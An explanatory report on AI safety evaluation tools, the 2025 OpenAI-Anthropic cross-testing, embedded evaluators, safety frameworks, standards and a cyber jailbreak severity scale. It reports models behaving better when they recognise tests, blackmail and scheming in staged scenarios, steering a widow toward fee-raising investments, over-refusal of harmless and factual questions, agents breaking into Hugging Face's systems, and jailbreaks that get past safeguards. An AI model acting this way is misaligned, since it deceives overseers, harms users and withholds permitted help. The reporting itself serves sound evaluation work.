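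Petri, like AILuminate, has trouble with models that recognise a test and behave better in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and changes to make the scenarios more realistic. The third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Outside researchers may not have those, so the most realistic tests will probably be easiest for the company that built the model to run.

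Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it has its own reason to keep the tool working. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. This is good evidence of use outside Anthropic, because the institute had its own tools and no need to please the company.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave up control of Petri in May 2026 to a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation. Anthropic's stated reason was neutrality. A rival may hesitate to publish scores from a tool that a competitor can change at will, and the public may doubt a company that grades itself with its own software. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who will pay for the upkeep. Petri has had three versions in seven months, which is a good record,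 but most of that work took place while a rich company controlled it.

Bloom tests a narrower range of behavior than Petri, but in more depth. A researcher who suspects that a model flatters its users can give Bloom a description of flattery. Bloom then generates many scenarios that might prompt it, runs them and reports how often the model flatters. Researchers can use Petri to find a problem and Bloom to measure it, and Petri's third version connects the two tools.

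OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, is a *classifier*, a model that sorts material into categories. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a website that changes its rules has to train a new one. OpenAI's model reads the rules each time it checks a message. A forum for video-game players could lift a ban on discussing cheating by editing a paragraph of its rules. The model is slower than a simple filter because reasoning about every message takes far more computing power.

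Anthropic released Petri under the MIT licence, which the UK institute also uses for Inspect, and OpenAI chose the similar Apache 2.0 licence for its classifiers. Both licences let anyone copy, alter and sell the software. A company could later stop issuing new versions, but it couldn't take back those it had already released.

Inspect, whose first version was funded by a government, shows that such tools don't have to come from developers. It splits a test into its tasks, the steps the model may take and the rule for scoring the result, and it can run the same test on models from many companies. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, moved its own measurements from in-house software to Inspect in January 2026. Inspect is useful partly because so many people use it. Laboratories can share tests written in its format without rewriting the code, and each new test gives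 other laboratories more reason to adopt the format. The government had a good reason to pay for the first version, because no company could expect to capture those gains.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic's team in a paper and OpenAI in a post (OpenAI, 2025).

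Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both also tested their own models for comparison. Each company accessed the other's models through its commercial API and relaxed some of its own external safety filters to allow the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which have further protections.

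In the largest part of Anthropic's work, an auditor that was the forerunner of Petri held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. In one, the auditor posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm and asked GPT-4.1 for advice on a cautious 68-year-old widow's savings. GPT-4.1 recommended riskier investments, including crypto and funds that use borrowed money, which would have raised the firm's yearly fees from about 1% of her savings to about 3%.

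| What the test looked for | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing; o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Anthropic | Rare: about 4% of extreme scenarios for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
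| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more things up |
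| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but it saw worrying behaviour from all of them in simulated settings. The results on factual questions are a poor basis for ranking the companies. A model that refuses 70% of questions avoids many errors but gives little help, and the two companies had evidently weighed accuracy against helpfulness differently.

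Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison, and the tests suited some models better than others. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and the software passed instructions about tools to OpenAI's models as plain text, which is not how OpenAI intends its models to receive them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the software couldn't run it.

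Other features of the design favoured whichever models the tester had not built. Anthropic wrote its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind. OpenAI's staff found some of their most effective hostile conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude, which may have quite different weak points. A Claude model scored Anthropic's tests, though it usually couldn't see which model it was marking.

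The most believable findings are the ones unflattering to the company reporting them, since companies don't often advertise a competitor's strengths. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's o3 was aligned as well as its own models or better. OpenAI wrote that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and outsiders can't tell whether this softened anything.

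The results were already out of date when they were published, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests, and said it improved on several of the faults Anthropic had found. Anthropic also reported progress in Claude Opus 4.1. The exercise could help both companies improve their tests, but it came too late to warn anyone about the models, which the public had been using for months.

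Both companies called the exercise a pilot. If there has been a second round, it has not received comparable publicity. OpenAI described how "future iterations" could be easier, but Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. Bowman and colleagues also thought that releasing test materials openly would reach more people with less effort. Six developers would need 15 separate agreements for every pair to test each other, but all six and anyone else could use the same open tool.

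OpenAI also concluded that more standardised testing software would help, and that government institutes could be especially useful in this area. Inspect had been free to download for about a year when the two companies began testing each other's models, so the obstacle was at least partly that each preferred the tools it already had.

### What outsiders learn from a company's records

Cross-testing through a public connection can show how a released model behaves, but not what happens inside a company. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it, but somebody had to read OpenAI's records to find out how the agents had come to do it.

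In a July post listed on its website, METR had already described the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. On 26 August it published its own report on the incident, which covers how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's *Featured Research* lists the report as a partnership.

Hugging Face could not have studied the agents' reasoning from its side of the attack, and a paper about OpenAI's released models would not have covered that reasoning either. The published report is close to a public good, because other developers can learn from the incident without suffering one themselves. But METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, and a company under less public scrutiny might have kept its records private.

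### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay on 12 September 2026 that called for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, explained that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents to the public.

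This promise is much more specific than "cooperate with other institutions", but it left the most contentious matters open. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

A month later Anthropic had carried out part of the promise. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It did not give them access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models.

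Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels:

- **First level:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level.
- **Second level:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
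- **Third level:** evaluators have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR was the only one at this level in October.

METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a complaint from a respected evaluator could look worse than the redaction itself. NDTV carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

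On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report after the pledge, though not a result of it. The report examines how much Anthropic's use of AI is speeding up its AI development. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

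METR examined internal data and held around 15 interviews over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains, the models behind this acceleration included several that Anthropic had not released, so an outsider with access to only the public models would have had little chance of measuring it.

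METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. Anthropic supplied non-public material for both reviews, and METR still disagreed with the company in each.

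### Who sees the evidence

METR's conclusions are public, but few people can check them. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The older agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the embedded evaluators' agreement allows only narrowly defined redactions. The next report from inside the company should show how much this change matters.

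Anyone can read METR's conclusions, but very few people can see the evidence behind them. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR, much as investors trust an auditor whose working papers they never see. METR made that decision easier by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a document that would help a competitor build dangerous models sooner would also help it win customers.

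Developers also have a practical reason for caution, because each organisation that receives their secrets is one more place from which someone can steal them. A non-profit will usually have a smaller security budget than the company it examines. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

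The other difficulty is independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably risk displeasing a company. Accenture is in a more awkward position because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, far more than METR has raised.

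According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but the law requires banks to admit inspectors they didn't choose. Anthropic chose METR and, because its pledge is voluntary, can also decide how long METR stays.

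## From company practice to shared standards

If a safety practice exists only in a company's own policy, the company can drop it at any time. Dropping it becomes awkward once other companies have adopted it, and may become illegal once a law refers to it. The White House accord and several earlier pledges promise shared standards, but they don't explain how one company's practice would become a rule for the others.

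### How a method becomes a rule

A rule of this kind can pass through five stages, though it may skip some of them.

| Stage | Who may take part | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal method | The company's own staff | The company, at any time |
| Joint paper | Whoever the authors invite | Everyone, including the companies that helped write it |
| Consortium specification | Members, and sometimes the public through comments | Anyone who doesn't need to work with the members' products |
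| Official standard | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Anyone, unless a customer or a law insists on it |
| Reference in law | Legislators and regulators, and those they consult | No company that the law covers |

A joint paper is easy to agree on because nobody has to follow it. The participants usually can't outvote one another, so the text tends to contain what each of them already does or could comfortably accept. A consortium specification has to be more exact, because two companies that have never spoken should be able to use it to build products that work together.

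Official standards bodies vote on drafts. At ISO, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies have no vote, but their employees often sit on the national committees. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes most official standards bodies as "industry-led and consensus-driven". Their standards are voluntary, but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation.

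European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the European Commission's request. Under European law, a company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that regulators assume it has met the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

Safety frameworks went from company policies and joint papers into law without first becoming a consortium specification or an official standard, so the laws refer to a document that each company writes for itself.

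### The Seoul deadline

The evaluator METR came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's May 2025 version requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches certain danger levels, one of which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's first comparison of such frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three policies.

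On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The full text, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't.

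Most pledges to cooperate lack either a deadline or evidence that can be checked, but this one has both. The deadline was the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and from that day anyone could check the signatories' websites for a framework. The UK AI Security Institute had also kept attention on the deadline by bringing signatories and outside researchers together for a conference on frameworks.

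An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has 11 published frameworks, one of them a draft by Elon Musk's xAI. By March 2025 METR counted 12. Four more companies had signed the commitments in the meantime. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit. So 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks within about seven weeks of the deadline, and the count was still 12 in December 2025.

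| What the signatory had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing practices; Samsung, a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

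The table follows a later version of METR's list. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem isn't specific to China. The other five companies without a framework are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The deadline seems to have pushed companies to act only once. Those that missed it faced no penalty, and none caught up in the rest of that year.

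Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a watchdog group's press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy in February 2025, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every component. The most demanding component concerns when to halt development or deployment. METR's December 2025 comparison lists nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but only six companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The wording in the Seoul text is "develop or deploy", so a lenient reader could accept either condition, but Cohere's framework contains neither.

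### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed marks come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

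These scores are low partly because the scale is demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and SaferAI based its criteria on its own earlier proposal for how AI companies should manage risk. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may overstate or understate what they do.

Comparing the companies with one another avoids some of these difficulties. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The developers could therefore write a much stronger common framework just by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%.

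Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for its members to agree on common definitions, and it has worked steadily on frameworks. It published a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and another on thresholds three days before the French summit. Between April and August 2025 it published four longer technical reports, on testing for dangerous capabilities, on risk types and thresholds, on safeguards, and on third-party assessments.

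A fifth report, from February 2026, covers cyberattacks. In it, the Frontier Model Forum compares its six members' thresholds and finds that they typically include versions of the same two dangers: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help.

Companies still word their thresholds differently, and the differences matter. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Microsoft's high-risk level is "meaningful uplift" for an attacker of low to medium skill. If a trial found that a model raised beginners' success rate from 20% to 30%, one company could call that meaningful and add safeguards, while another could release the model. The Forum acknowledges the problem and suggests that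 it may be useful to agree on what "significant" uplift is.

More exact thresholds are possible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any company may copy, includes one that a model crosses when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this only as an illustration, and the number may be wrong, but two companies that used it would at least know whether they disagreed.

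The Forum's reports, which are free to read, have given its members a shared vocabulary and a fair picture of one another's policies. They are not yet a standard, because a company could agree with everything in them and still set its threshold at any level.

### How lawmakers used the frameworks

Two sets of legal rules now depend on these documents. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and those with the most capable models can show that they comply by signing its *Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

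The Code keeps the structure of the voluntary frameworks but sets stricter requirements. Risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so that companies have to plan for dangers before they arise. The Code also addresses the weakness in governance found in SaferAI's study, where the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from the Commission's digital department, explains that a signatory must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The signatory's framework must describe who does each.

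The public may see less of a framework written for the European Code than of one written for the Seoul commitments. Signatories of the Code give the full document to the AI Office, but METR assumes in its template that the public will get summaries "as necessary".

California's Senate Bill 53 puts more weight on publication. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear, and the sum is small for companies of this size. Even so, developers can now be penalized for ignoring a document that used to be voluntary.

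The Californian law also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A paper by the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly qualify as one of these, which would give it some legal weight even though only the Forum's six members had agreed to it.

Neither the Seoul pledge nor the Californian law stops a company from rewriting its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. In its February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

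A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to hold back a model they couldn't make safe, with no exception for a close race. The text does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but it seems a stretch to count removing that last resort as such a change.

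Anthropic isn't the only company to measure risk relative to its competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks do this, and warned that it could collectively weaken standards. If each company is allowed to relax its standards when another has, the least careful company sets the level for all of them.

### Content Credentials and the Model Context Protocol

Developers have agreed on exact, widely used specifications in other areas. Two of the best known have commercial as well as public uses.

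*Content Credentials* are a record of where an image, video or sound file came from. The specification is the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021. It works in roughly this way:

1. The camera or program that makes the file writes down facts about it, such as the date, the device and whether an AI model generated it.
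2. It adds a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing the contents changes the code.
3. It signs the whole record with a digital certificate that identifies the maker of the camera or program.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If they don't match, somebody has altered the file or the record.

Content Credentials can show that a photograph came from a certain camera, but not that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. They are also easy to lose, because many websites strip out such data when a user uploads a file, and screenshots don't include it. A missing record therefore doesn't prove anything about where an image came from or whether it is genuine.

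C2PA is a project within the Linux Foundation's family of organisations, which host software and specifications shared by competing companies. Its steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon as well as Adobe, Sony and the BBC. OpenAI attaches C2PA credentials to images from ChatGPT, and some cameras and phones add them to ordinary photographs. Any company can use the specification without joining C2PA.

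Governments have provided some of the demand. Marking AI-made content was among the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on those promises. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks from 2 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The first published list of signatories to the accompanying code of practice had more than 180 organisations. The Act doesn't name C2PA, but a company that already uses Content Credentials is closer to complying.

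The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way to connect AI assistants to other services, so that they can read a calendar or search a company's files, for example. Each such connection used to need its own software, so linking ten assistants to 50 services would have required 500 connectors. If they all follow MCP, each assistant and each service needs only one piece of software, for a total of 60.

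MCP specifies the messages that pass between an assistant and a service. The service runs a small program called a server, which sends the assistant a list of the information it holds and the actions it can perform. The assistant's model chooses an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result in a format the assistant can read.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it the following March, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board handles money and membership, while MCP's maintainers decide technical questions and consider proposals from anyone. At the time, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software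 kits. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the number of people using MCP is much smaller.

### Why these standards spread faster

MCP went from one company's project to a shared standard in about a year. Safety frameworks had existed for three years by September 2026, but developers still had not agreed on what "significant" meant.

Adopting MCP immediately lets a company's assistant use thousands of existing servers, while staying out annoys the company's customers. This is a coordination problem. Anthropic didn't need a pledge to give the protocol away, because every new server made its own assistant more useful.

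Content Credentials have spread more slowly, and incentives may explain this. A camera maker pays to sign a photograph, but much of the benefit goes to newspaper readers who may never buy a camera. A website that preserves the record also does work that benefits others. A developer that sets a strict safety threshold gets even less in return for its testing costs and delayed releases.

Bad MCP implementations are also easy to spot because the connection fails, but a badly set safety threshold looks much like a good one until a dangerous model arrives.

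MCP contains both kinds of rule. A server that sends badly formed messages won't work. The specification also says every application should get the user's consent before a model takes an action, but it acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. An application that never asks for consent will still work, and some users will find it more convenient.

### Where the official standards stand

ISO's best-known AI standard has also spread for commercial reasons. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, and business customers like to see the certificate. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had one. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not its models, so a company with excellent procedures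 could still release a dangerous model.

The joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has also published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. None of these sets a capability level at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up the responsible joint committee in June 2021. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) lists a draft standard on quality management that reached public enquiry, the stage for outside comments, in October 2025. A year later, it became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026.

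According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, companies that follow the standard, EN 18286:2026, are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications or controls access to education, to have a quality management system, and is not specific to frontier models. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice has to serve until a harmonised standard exists.

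A new committee took more than five years to produce one usable standard. The EU postponed its rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI used as a safety component in regulated products to August 2028. According to Mondaq, one reason was to give the standards bodies time to finish.

People outside the committees can't easily tell what AI developers have contributed to this work, because companies take part through national delegations and the drafts rarely identify who proposed which clause. The Seoul signatories promised to contribute to international standards without specifying a date or document, so outsiders can't count how many kept that promise, as they did with the frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's contributions are easier to find because it publishes its comments. By July 2026 it had listed four sets of comments to NIST and its AI centre, including one on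 an outline for a testing standard, but none to ISO or the European bodies.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the secrecy has begun to worry officials too. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue with the Commission in November, a month after the first standard appeared.

### Do companies write the rules to suit themselves?

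Critics of this system argue that large companies write standards that fit what they already do and are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The evidence about who takes part is strong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the European committee's members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but they often lack the money or don't know they are allowed to. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that most participants come from large multinational companies, which can keep teams of experts on the work for years.

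Reading the finished standards can also cost money. ISO and the European standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their texts, so an official standard can be less of a public good than MCP, which anyone can read for free. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling may eventually make it harder to raise money this way.

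Delay gives participants another kind of influence. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" only if the standards process fails, so a company that wants the rules to arrive later may benefit from a slow committee even if it doesn't persuade the other members.

All this shows that companies have the opportunity to shape the rules, but not that they have bent them. The best evidence of bias in the rules' text comes from safety frameworks, where each developer still sets its own thresholds and few have put an executive in charge of risk. The evidence that developers have used safety rules to shut out rivals is weaker. The heaviest duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them.

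Developers reply that nobody else knows enough to write the rules. They are partly right, because only they can study their unreleased models, and METR's most important findings about Anthropic depended on data from inside the company. But writing a rule about a model takes a different skill from knowing how the model behaves. METR came up with safety frameworks, and its free template is more exact about cyberattacks than the frameworks of several Forum members.

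The developers' better argument is that lawmakers can build on an industry draft without accepting it unchanged. European officials adopted the idea of thresholds but required them to be measurable. They also required companies to assign responsibility for risk, which most of the frameworks had barely mentioned. This is a fair defence of letting companies go first, provided the public authority has staff who can tell what the draft leaves out.

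## How the industry got a common scale for rating jailbreaks

In 2026, AI developers took only about five months to produce a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, though they have gone three years without agreeing on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published the scale, which covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The FMF's founders had promised shared best practices in 2023, but the more immediate reason for the scale seems to have been that the US government had forced one of them to suspend a model.

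### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to halt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a report that someone had jailbroken it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the cause of the halt was an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

A *universal* jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, whereas a narrow one works on only one or a few prompts, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had achieved zero universal jailbreaks for the first time. So Anthropic's safeguards could have improved a great deal, as the company said, and somebody could still have got past them, as the government said.

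They had no agreed way to discuss how much the second fact mattered. Anthropic argued that a common scale would let developers "speak to governments (and vice versa) in consistent terms". We can't tell whether such a scale would have changed the government's decision, because officials may have considered even a narrow jailbreak too dangerous.

Anthropic proposed a scale when it announced Fable 5's return after a brief suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies drafting the scale with Anthropic. All three were partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to help trusted security specialists find and fix software flaws. By 4 July, Fable 5 was available worldwide again and Anthropic had published a draft.

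Anthropic and its partners modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. 0DIN, which pays researchers to report flaws in AI systems, was already scoring jailbreaks in a similar way before the dispute. In March 2026, its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* described a "CVSS-like" score that it was using on hundreds of submissions a month. But the leading developers hadn't agreed to use such a score.

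### How Anthropic's draft worked

Anthropic called its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intended each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If the answer is nowhere, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
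2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential can score 0.

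The assessor adds the four scores to get a level. Anthropic allowed assessors to raise that level, for instance if the developer had no quick fix, but never to lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0 rating to a database attack drawn from common tutorials.

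Because the rating depends on a comparison with existing tools, it can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have provided a large capability gain. The same jailbreak would provide no gain today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

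Anthropic had a stake in how such a scale was designed. The government had just halted its model over a jailbreak that was reportedly narrow, and the draft scale scores narrow jailbreaks lower. A jailbreak that unlocks only what other models already offer gets the lowest rating. That rule is sensible for a company deciding what to repair first, but people outside Anthropic needed to check it. Anthropic asked for critiques from academia, industry, civil society and government.

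### What the Forum published

The Frontier Model Forum had released Version 1.0 of its own scale by 9 November, the date of Kumari's article about it in *Explained*. This scale also has four categories, and assessors score each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

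| Category | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do as much with existing models or tools | The model is about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
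| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised computing | Anyone can look it up |

The first two categories measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The assessor adds the severity and likelihood results to reach a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the final rating, so it can override the total.

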